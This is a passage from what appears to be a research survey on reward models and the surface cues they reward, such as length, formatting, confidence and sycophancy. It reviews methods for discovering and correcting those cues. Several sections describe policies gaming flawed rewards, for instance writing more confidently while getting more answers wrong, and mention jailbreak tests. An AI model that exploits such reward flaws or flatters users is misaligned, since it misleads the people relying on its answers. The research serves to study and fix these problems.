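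Some newer methods still depend on a list of cues. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a reward model differently for each new dataset, but it chooses the corrections from attributes named in advance, such as length and confidence. Two other methods propose their own cues, one from human votes and the other from a reward model's scores.

### Describing how two answers differ

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) starts with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's records how the two differ, but people can't interpret the result because each number mixes many things together.

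A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that can separate the mixture. It describes each difference with a vocabulary of 32 patterns, called features, and uses only about four of them per pair:

difference between A and B ≈ sum over features of amount × pattern

Training adjusts the patterns so that the sum is as close as possible to the original 1,536 numbers. Because the network can use only four features per pair, it does best with patterns that recur in many pairs, such as one answer having headings when the other doesn't. If A has headings and B refuses to answer, the amounts might be +0.9 for headings, −0.6 for refusal and zero for nearly everything else.

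To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large amounts of it and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different samples. GPT-5-mini then uses each description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose labels correlate best with how much of the feature each pair has. They drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

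This check is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a description can pass even if it captures only a small part of what the feature measures. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the answers themselves.

Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature, the researchers fit a regression that also controls for length:

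P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(constant + weight × amount of the feature + length weight × difference in words)

They report the result as a change in win rate, which is A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature minus A's predicted win rate when B has more. A change of +20 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time and the other answer wins about 40%.

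### What predicts votes in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The Reddit dataset contains pairs of comments written by people, and the winner in each pair has at least twice as many upvotes as the loser. PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety, and Tulu 3 is a data mixture for training language models. The table shows some of the features they found.

| Preference data | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
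|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
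| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Talks about being an AI | −20 |

Many of these features concern content rather than presentation. The method finds whatever distinguishes the answers, so a person has to decide which features are surface cues.

The features that predict which answer wins also differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but hurt in PRISM. The raters may have different tastes, but the Reddit jokes may also be funnier, since people wrote the Reddit comments and language models wrote the HH-RLHF answers.

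The datasets also conflict on refusals. Arena users usually vote against them. In most of the pairs where this feature is strongest, one model refused a request for sexual or otherwise toxic text and the other fulfilled it. The result isn't surprising, because the voter is the person who made the request. Raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tend to vote against answers that comply with harmful requests. Developers often combine such datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

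The correlation between mentioning sustainability and losing can mislead, because raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. In the examples, someone asks what to wear to a formal event or how to build a website, and the losing answer talks about renting clothes or using renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically center or left. But a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

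Averages can also hide differences between raters. Raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

### How much of the voting the features explain

On average, the features achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranges from 93% for Chatbot Arena to 30% for HH-RLHF, where they miss most of what makes votes predictable.

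Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that raters wrote for their choices. In 60% of cases the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. This is good evidence that the features describe things people notice, but weaker evidence about why raters chose as they did, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed.

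Votes can reveal a feature only if the answers in the dataset differ on it. If no answer has triple spaces, for example, the votes can't show whether raters reward them. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values, and differ more in subject matter.

The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. This makes sense for studying taste, but the method can't detect a cue that works by hiding errors, as a confident tone may.

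### Reversing 1,000 votes

Because the method links each feature to particular pairs, a developer can find the votes responsible for an unwanted preference and change them. Movva and colleagues took the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser, so that the refusal won. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Arena data with and without these swaps and tested it on RewardBench 2.

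Without the swaps, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised this to 46.2%, the 37-point gain the paper reports. General performance, meaning accuracy on the other parts of the test, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error, so a small loss is possible.

The result shows that a limited number of votes can do a lot of damage, but 46.2% is still a poor score. Movva and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired reward model, so they didn't test whether the repair would make a chatbot safer. The refusal wins in every swapped pair, which could also teach the reward model to favor refusing harmless requests.

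With these swaps, the researchers also overrule Arena's users, who did want the answers they voted for. That is easy to defend for dangerous requests but would be harder to defend for jokes or bullet points.

The same swaps moved 16 of the 30 models on Arena by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Some of a model's apparent strength on the leaderboard therefore comes from its willingness to do what other models refuse.

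### Explanations that must change the score

He and colleagues' RewardExplainer looks for cues in a reward model instead of in votes. Its explainer, a language model, reads a question and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and proposes short reasons for the difference in score. He and colleagues call these reasons mechanisms, and one example is "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

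A plausible reason may still be wrong, so each one has to pass two tests:

- adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer must raise its score
- removing it from the higher-scoring answer must lower its score

The explainer first learns to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and a rewriting model carries out both tests. The explainer is then trained with direct preference optimization, using the reasons that pass as preferred examples and those that fail as rejected ones. It learns to propose reasons that are more likely to pass, so a developer can use it on new pairs without rewriting anything.

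One of the paper's examples is the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to it. The first, which works through several steps to reach 24, scored 4.8, and the second, which just states 4, scored 2.4. Adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6. This model evidently scores answers higher for appearing to show work, even when the result is wrong.

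Most proposed reasons failed at least one of the two tests. After the second stage of training, between 38% and 48% passed both, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's own reasons passed 35% to 38% of the time.

A false reason can also pass the tests easily by luck, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If a false reason moved each score up or down at random, it would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Suppose that 45% of reasons pass and that true reasons always do. Then about 27% of all reasons are true and another 18% are false but pass by luck, so four in ten of the reasons that pass are false. Requiring a minimum change, or testing each reason on many pairs, would remove most of these false reasons.

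### Six mechanisms from one reward model

To find unwanted cues, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model ranked the two answers differently from people. GPT-5.5 then merged the remaining reasons into six mechanisms. The paper illustrates them with variations on an answer about an updated model's performance, "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

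| Mechanism | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same point after "In other words" |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the user's figures before answering |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | "Should expect" replaces "can expect" |
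| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Padding, prestige language and assertiveness are close to cues that researchers already test. The others are more useful as discoveries. Repeating someone's details back to them can make an answer seem attentive, and giving a percentage can make it seem careful. The percentage isn't purely a matter of presentation, though, because nothing in the question supports the figure of 80–90%.

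RewardExplainer can propose any cue, but its training steered it toward familiar ones. GPT-4o, which wrote the first examples, was instructed to consider shortcuts such as unnecessary length, prestige language, confidence and validation. About a fifth of the training examples also came from datasets built around known weaknesses of reward models, including Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

The Movva method has a milder version of this problem. GPT-5's instructions included "does not discuss sustainability or the environment" as an example of a feature. The example could influence how GPT-5 worded a description, but the autoencoder had found the underlying pattern before GPT-5 received any pairs.

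The six mechanisms also rest on little data. If RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people on 15 of the 50 pairs, each pair had three reasons, and 45% of those reasons passed, only about 20 would have been left to merge. A disagreement also doesn't show that people dislike the cue, since someone who likes long answers may still reject one that is wrong.

### Retraining on the mechanisms

He and colleagues then retrained each of three reward models using the mechanisms they had found for it. As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair, GPT-4o added the unwanted feature to rejected answers. For each reward model, between 528 and 811 pairs passed a quality check, and the researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

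Any extra training might help, so they also trained a version of each model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table shows accuracy on two tests of whether superficial features and similar tricks mislead a reward model.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With mechanism pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
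| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

The comparison with ordinary pairs shows that more than half of each model's improvement on RewardHackBench came from extra training of any kind. Beyond that, the mechanism pairs added 2 to 3 points for the two weaker models and almost nothing for Skywork. On JudgeBiasBench, they added 4 to 5 points for the weaker models.

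In RewardHackBench's style category, which should be closest to surface cues, training on the mechanism pairs worked no better than training on ordinary pairs for any of the three models. It worked better on sycophancy, where training on ordinary pairs made all three models worse than before. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgment, the retrained models scored between 1.3 points lower and 1.7 points higher than the originals.

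### Combining discovery with experiments on people

Movva et al. describe which features predict human votes but acknowledge that they can't tell whether a feature caused any of those votes. He et al. change the feature and measure the effect, but they do so on a reward model, whose preferences may come from something other than its raters.

Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced the raters. Their method is therefore a reasonable way to predict what a reward model might learn, even where it is weak evidence of what raters like. If a feature predicts votes and raises a reward model's scores, but people shown a counterfactual pair are indifferent to it, the reward model has probably learned a correlation rather than a preference. To establish that, researchers would have to test the same feature on the votes, the reward model and new raters.

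Wang and colleagues come closest to this. In their method, a language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that seem to earn reward. Other models add or remove each feature, and the search keeps those that raise the reward model's score but lower an LLM judge's rating. It then tries variations on these. The search for the triple spaces began with a typo in a sampled answer. Typos lowered the reward, and the search moved on to doubled words, extra spaces and finally triple spaces. Because the search creates new variations, it can find cues that are absent from existing answers.

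Three different models wrote the final rewrites, to limit the influence of any one model's habits. Of the 17 candidate cues, 10 were confirmed on new questions. A cue's effect can also depend on the topic. Lists barely changed the reward model's scores across a broad mix of prompts, but raised them by 2.3 points in answers to how-to questions.

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of human raters, and removed candidate cues that they themselves didn't consider undesirable. One of the ten that remained was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. The judge could also miss cues that it favors, such as sycophancy, which LLM judges favored in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

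Using human raters would be expensive but feasible. Suppose researchers take 20 features from votes and from a search like Wang and colleagues', and make 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature. With three raters per pair, that is 6,000 judgments. About one useless feature in 20 would pass the usual significance test by chance, so researchers would need to retest the promising features on new pairs. Retesting the best five with 625 pairs each would take another 9,375 judgments and reduce the standard error to 2 percentage points.

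Some of those pairs should come from the factual questions that Movva and colleagues left out. Both versions should contain planted errors for raters to mark, to test whether a newly found cue makes people miss mistakes.

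## Training reward models on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj et al. and He et al. repaired reward models by adding a cue to the worse answer in each pair. Two other methods also change the content of answers. Crome improves or damages a single quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and the other method addresses length. Both methods adapt an idea that researchers first used on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

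### From swapped pronouns to edited film reviews

The earliest counterfactual data augmentation used simple programs. One copied sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" also appeared with "she". A model trained on both copies is less likely to associate doctors with men. But this method only works for cues that somebody has already thought of.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided this by having crowd workers edit what should matter, in this case the sentiment of film reviews. The workers made positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, without making unnecessary changes. In one review, they changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and 3 stars to 8.

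In the original data, words like "horror" went with negative reviews and words like "romantic" went with positive ones. The editors had no reason to change these words, so each edited review kept them but had the opposite label. In the combined data, the words no longer predicted the label.

A simple classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 80% of new original reviews right but only 51% of edited ones, which is close to guessing. Training on the edited reviews as well raised its accuracy to 84% on original reviews and 87% on edited ones. Doubling the number of original reviews instead gave 85% and 54%. The edits also helped BERT, a stronger language model, with other kinds of text. For example, it classified 85% of Amazon product reviews correctly, compared with 80% when trained on the same amount of unedited data.

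### When the edits are too similar

Later results were mixed, and Joshi and He (2021) explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second is "The two children are eating something". An editor can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes a verb, the model can learn to rely only on verbs and may miss a change from "two" to "three".

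They also analyzed a toy model in which real features determine the label and other features are only correlated with it. Training finds the right weights if editors change all the real features, but if they change only some, the unchanged ones are indistinguishable from the merely correlated features. In this model, partial editing is worse than no editing when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal.

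In a similar result with real text, a model trained on edits that inserted words got 79% of new insertions right but 68% of word replacements. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data got 75% of those replacements right. Training on more kinds of edit improved accuracy on another dataset, even with the number of examples fixed.

The edits could also strengthen a cue. Editors often created contradictions by adding words such as "not", which were already associated with contradictions in the original data. On a test where such words were misleading, the model trained on edited examples got 50% right, while the one trained on ordinary data got 58%.

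Freer edits, which change more of the text, may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to write such edits. Training on them worked better than training on crowd workers' edits in most tests on other kinds of text, but the crowd workers' edits worked better for tests on human-edited reviews.

Training a reward model on pairs that differ only in accuracy could teach it to neglect relevance or clarity, so the edits need to cover most of the qualities that make an answer good.

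### How Crome makes its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, most of them at Google DeepMind, try to cover more by asking a language model what matters for each question. They start with UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs of answers and use Gemini 2.0 Flash to make new ones:

1. Gemini names five qualities that should matter in an answer to the question, such as accuracy or conciseness.
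2. It rewrites the worse answer in the pair to improve one quality at a time. Each improved version counts as better than the original.
3. It rewrites the better answer to damage one quality at a time. Each damaged version counts as worse than the original.
4. Srivastava and colleagues also take two answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie.

For example, both answers in one tied pair discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a 17th-century comedy, but the new question asks a programmer about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting devices. Neither answer helps with that question, so a reward model has no good reason to prefer either.

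This produces about 20 new pairs for every original one. The researchers keep those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, which leaves 3.5 times as much training data as they started with. They estimate that the rewriting costs about $120, compared with $300 to train the reward model.

### Why a tie teaches indifference

Crome uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss for ordinary pairs and a symmetrical version of it for ties. Training tries to make these losses small:

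loss for an ordinary pair = −log sigmoid(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

loss for a tied pair = −½ × [log sigmoid(score of A − score of B) + log sigmoid(score of B − score of A)]

| Gap between the scores | Loss if the pair has a winner | Loss if the pair is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

With an ordinary pair, the loss keeps falling as the better answer's score rises further above the other's. With a tie, the loss is smallest when the scores are equal, and it rises equally whichever answer is ahead. Training therefore shrinks the gap between the two answers about *The Chances* whether the reward model favors the longer or the shorter one. If the cue always belongs to the worse answer, the loss has no such minimum, so training can keep increasing the penalty on the cue.

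Ties don't necessarily remove a bias, though. In the earlier toy case, the longer answer won 60 of 100 pairs and got a lead of 0.41. Adding 100 ties, each worth half a win, gives it 110 wins out of 200, or 55%, and reduces the lead to 0.20. With 300 ties, the lead is 0.10. The lead reaches zero only if the model also learns to recognize the quality that decided the original pairs.

A reward model could also satisfy these ties and still favor longer answers. Because its input includes the question, it could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score while scoring relevant answers higher when they are longer. Researchers would therefore need to test whether the ties work.

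### How well Crome works

The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that three reward models built on Gemma 2 9B judged correctly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs to the training data. For instance, it pairs an answer to the question with an answer to a different question and labels the relevant one as better. The last column shows the percentage for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it judged the answers itself.

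| Category | Original data only | RRM | Crome | Gemini itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
| Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 85.0 |

Crome beat RRM by 5.3 percentage points on average, 12.4 on safety and 7.1 on reasoning. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported slightly higher figures of 5.4, 13.2 and 7.2 in an earlier version of the paper. On safety, RRM did worse than the model trained on the original data alone, which Crome beat by 9.7 points.

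Extra data doesn't explain the result. RRM had a similar amount, and giving it 50% more made almost no difference.

But the size of the gain varies a lot. The models in the table read both answers together and pick one. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to score each answer separately, as most reward models do, Crome's lead over RRM was only 2.0 points. Across three base models and both designs, the lead ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points.

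Crome's advantage over RRM was also smaller with better training data. With 20,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, Crome averaged about 90.4% and RRM 88.6%. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, Crome led by 1.6 points overall. It did much better than RRM on factual accuracy and safety, but worse on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

### Tests of surface cues

RewardBench measures general judgment, so a higher score doesn't show that a model relies less on surface cues. Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that should leave the right choice unchanged, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. Its creators hadn't released it, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description.

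Crome got about 73% right and RRM about 64%. Crome did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but three of them account for about 60% of the average gain. Those three put a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, before a dangerous request. If all four jailbreak tests are left out, the average gain is about 4 points. The gain on paraphrases was 5.6 points.

Crome also did 31 points worse than RRM on a test that adds the losing program's code after the winning program's, and vice versa, where the added code never runs. Crome evidently hadn't learned to ignore everything irrelevant.

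A test of length gives clearer evidence. It used 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome chose correctly in 83% of them, compared with 68% for RRM and 64% for the model trained on the original data. A reward model that penalized length would also do well here, so the test needs a matching set in which the correct answer is longer, though Crome's high overall score makes a strong length penalty unlikely.

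### Choosing the best of several answers

In a best-of-N test, Gemma 2 9B generated up to 32 answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Crome and RRM each chose one, and GPT-4 compared their choices. When Crome and RRM chose from four answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 28% of the time and RRM's 14%, and rated the rest as ties. When they chose from 32, the figures were 45% and 22%.

The gap grew from 14 to 23 points because the two reward models' picks tied less often when there were more answers to choose from. Crome's pick won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties in both cases, so the larger gap doesn't mean that its advantage grew with N.

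On harmful prompts, choosing among more answers made the results worse for both Crome and RRM, though less so for Crome. When the number of answers increased from two to 32, the success rate of attempts to get harmful content rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM.

The researchers also trained a policy on each reward model's preferences. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of chatbot answers, Crome's policy won 59.9% of comparisons and RRM's won 56.2%, after an adjustment for length.

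### Which parts of Crome help?

Srivastava and colleagues tested what the ties contributed by training versions of Crome without them and with other kinds of ties. The table shows the gain over RRM in percentage points.

| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Improved and damaged answers only | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| With unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrases as ties | +3.3 | +9.9 |
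| With matched-content ties | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| With unrelated-question and matched-content ties | +4.6 | +11.3 |

A matched-content tie pairs the better of two answers with a version of the worse one, rewritten to be equally good while keeping its original style. It is the closest of these to a counterfactual pair for surface cues.

These averages don't support the paper's claim that every kind of tie improved on having none. Most of Crome's advantage came from the improved and damaged answers. Unrelated-question ties added about 2 points on RewardBench, almost all from hard chat, where Crome went from 7 points behind RRM to slightly ahead. On reWordBench, which is closer to a test of surface cues, the ties slightly reduced the gain.

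This fits the worry that a reward model can learn to score irrelevant answers alike but still let style affect its scores for relevant ones. Matched-content ties, which keep the original question, did best on reWordBench, but they are harder to make because the rewriter has to get the content right.

### Changing length and content separately

Crome's ties are meant to work for cues nobody has named. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) address only length. They selected 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, such as by removing filler, while others kept the length but changed the content, such as by removing details or substituting information.

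The researchers discarded the original preference labels and had a 3-billion-parameter reward model judge each pair again. Suppose it prefers long answer A to short answer B. They replace A with a version with the same meaning that is as short as B, and also try lengthening B. If the model changes its choice in more than half of these comparisons, they conclude that it preferred A for its length. This happened in 47% of pairs.

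For these pairs, the new training data contains the shortened A and the original B, with B labeled the winner. It also contains original answers paired with damaged versions of the same length, with the original labeled the winner. The training data has about 412,000 pairs in total.

The meaning of the first kind of label depends on what the rewriting changed. Suppose A's content is worth 1 point, B's is worth 2, and the reward model gives A a 2-point bonus for length. A wins 3 to 2. After shortening, A loses 2 to 1, and B really is better. But suppose A's content was worth 2.5 points and shortening it removed something useful, leaving it worth 1.5. B wins again, and the label is correct for the new pair, but the researchers would wrongly conclude that A had originally won only because of its length.

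Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to check whether rewrites had kept their meaning. It rejected only about 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini almost always preserved the meaning or the classifier accepted rewrites it should have rejected.

### What happened to the reward model and the policy

The next table compares an existing reward model, two that Kim and colleagues trained on the new pairs, and ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for length and quality. The second column covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the much shorter answer. The last three columns describe a policy trained against each reward model and compared with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval.

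| Reward model | RewardBench | Pairs won by a shorter answer | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Length of policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 48.6% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 100% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 50% |
| New pairs, from the base language model | 48.6% | 50.8% | 30.7% | 36.1% | 52% |
| New pairs, from the existing model | 50.6% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 37.2% | 55% |

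When people preferred the shorter of two answers, the existing reward model agreed with them only a quarter of the time. Training on the counterfactual pairs raised agreement to about half. This is a large reduction in length bias, but it makes the model only about as accurate as guessing on these comparisons.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The RewardBench results can't support the claim about general performance, because guessing also scores 50% on that benchmark and none of these models did meaningfully better overall. The existing model got 72% right on chat and 33% on safety, which a preference for longer answers could explain. After full retraining, it scored between 49% and 53% in every category. The retraining seems to have removed the length preference without making the model much better at recognizing quality.

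The policy results are more convincing. The best policy won slightly more comparisons than the one trained against the existing reward model, and its adjusted win rate was almost twice as high, with answers little more than half as long. Shorter answers alone can't explain this, because the ODIN policy's answers were even shorter and won far less often.

The new reward models must therefore have rewarded something useful that RewardBench didn't detect. They may have learned it from the equal-length pairs with damaged content, the only ones that directly show what a worse answer looks like. Training on each kind of pair separately would test this. The policy also had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might need a better reward model to improve.

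### Can a language model say what counts as quality?

Both methods depend on a language model to change quality in the intended direction. Crome also uses the model to identify the attributes that make up quality. Srivastava and colleagues call the attributes on Gemini's list "causal" and treat the rest, including length and formatting, as spurious, but they acknowledge that the list is only a proxy for the true causes.

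Surface cues are hard to separate from quality even in the paper's own example, where a user asks for a table showing two causes of global warming. One rewrite makes the answer more concise, which directly trains the reward model to prefer less text. Crome's success on the length test may come partly from such pairs rather than from the pairs labeled as ties. Formatting is also part of what makes the answer good, because the user asked for a table.

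To test the choice of qualities, the researchers replaced Gemini's lists with five surface attributes: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The resulting reward model was clearly worse. This shows that Gemini's lists are better than a deliberately poor one, but not that they are right or complete. If Gemini often leaves out an important quality, such as admitting uncertainty, the added pairs do little to train the reward model to score it higher.

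A reward model might also just be learning to reproduce Gemini's judgments. Srivastava and colleagues reject this explanation because Crome scored higher on RewardBench than Gemini did. That rules out simple copying, but Crome's biggest gain was on safety, where it came within a point of Gemini. Much of that gain could come from Gemini's standard for safe answers, passed on through the rewrites. When the researchers used Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini, Crome's average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, so the results depend on which model defines quality.

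If the language model that defines quality favors a surface cue, training on its rewrites could teach the reward model to favor that cue too. The LLM judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, for example, favored sycophancy. A model with the same bias might name "supportiveness" as a quality and try to improve an answer by making it agree with the user.

Crome's filter could increase the share of pairs with the wrong label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new pairs are mislabeled, and the ordinary reward model recognizes the better answer 80% of the time. It will disagree with the label on 190 of the 950 correctly labeled pairs and 40 of the 50 mislabeled ones. If the researchers keep only the pairs where it disagrees, 17% of them will be mislabeled, up from 5%.

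Human checks could catch such errors, but both papers describe only automatic ones. In Crome, a language model verifies the rewrites before the reward model filters them. The original pairs don't add human judgment either. They come from UltraFeedback, which the paper calls human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings.

Kaushik and colleagues had three other crowd workers check each edited sentence pair, and discarded about 9% of the data. They paid $0.15 per check. At that rate, three people could check each of 1,000 randomly chosen rewrites for $450, though long answers would cost more. The checkers could judge whether the intended quality had changed, whether anything else had, and which version was better.

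In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues train a decoder to infer a prompt's intent from a candidate answer, and use the decoder's errors to guide the reward model's training. This approach, which doesn't involve asking a language model for a list of qualities, could discourage padding and flattery that have little to do with the question. It seems less suited to catching factual mistakes, because an answer that names the wrong capital of France still makes it obvious what the user asked.

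## Whether a corrected reward model stays corrected in training

Developers usually test a repaired reward model by having it judge a fixed set of answer pairs and checking whether it still favors the cue. In training, though, the policy writes its own answers and keeps changing them to raise its score. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, argues that correcting one cue can push the policy towards another, and proves that a test on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. In its main experiment, a small model trained with a penalty on length wrote shorter answers, but it also got more trivia questions wrong while claiming to be slightly more confident.

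### How removing one cue can strengthen another

Language models often write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and alternatives. If a reward model gives higher scores for both length and confidence, the two rewards partly cancel out in training, since a policy that writes more also tends to hedge more. If a developer then removes the reward for length, nothing offsets the reward for confidence.

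Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. With features measured in standard deviations, and a standard penalty for drifting from the starting policy, training changes confidence by:

rise in confidence = reward for confidence + (correlation of length with confidence × reward for length)

If the rewards for length and confidence are each 1 point and the correlation between the two is −0.5, training raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Removing the reward for length doubles that rise to 1, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

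The relevant correlation between length and confidence is the one in the starting policy's answers. A benchmark contains other models' answers, in which the two may be unrelated or even rise together.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight models to the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues had collected, using only posts where the community blamed the poster. Replies that endorsed the poster's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favor endorsement. But this is only a correlation, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts had no clear relation to length.

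### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the corrected version. They check whether the second policy's answers are better and whether any cue other than the corrected one has changed.

| Change in real quality | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
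| Same | No effect | Substitution (harmless so far) |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also happen because the cue carried real information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more complete, and then even a weak correction can make the policy worse. To find out which is the cause, the developer can apply a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction and see whether any of them improves the policy.

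A developer may be happy with a successful correction that has a side effect, because the answers are better overall. The side effect still matters if the next round of corrections has to address it.

### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

The impossibility theorem shows that no test that uses only a fixed set of answers can predict the outcome of training in every case, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Lamparth and colleagues prove it by constructing four cases that give identical results on any such test but turn out differently in training.

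In all four cases, the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, although only quality should count. The correction removes length from the sum. Only the starting policy differs between cases. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so the test scores are too. The table uses the simplified formula, with one small correlation set to 0.1 for illustration.

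| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality in the first row, where the starting policy's longer answers are usually worse, but lowers it in the last row, where they are usually better.

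The third row counts as substitution even though confidence falls, because the definition includes changes in either direction. This is an odd use of the word, but the proof doesn't depend on that usage, since confidence would rise if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5.

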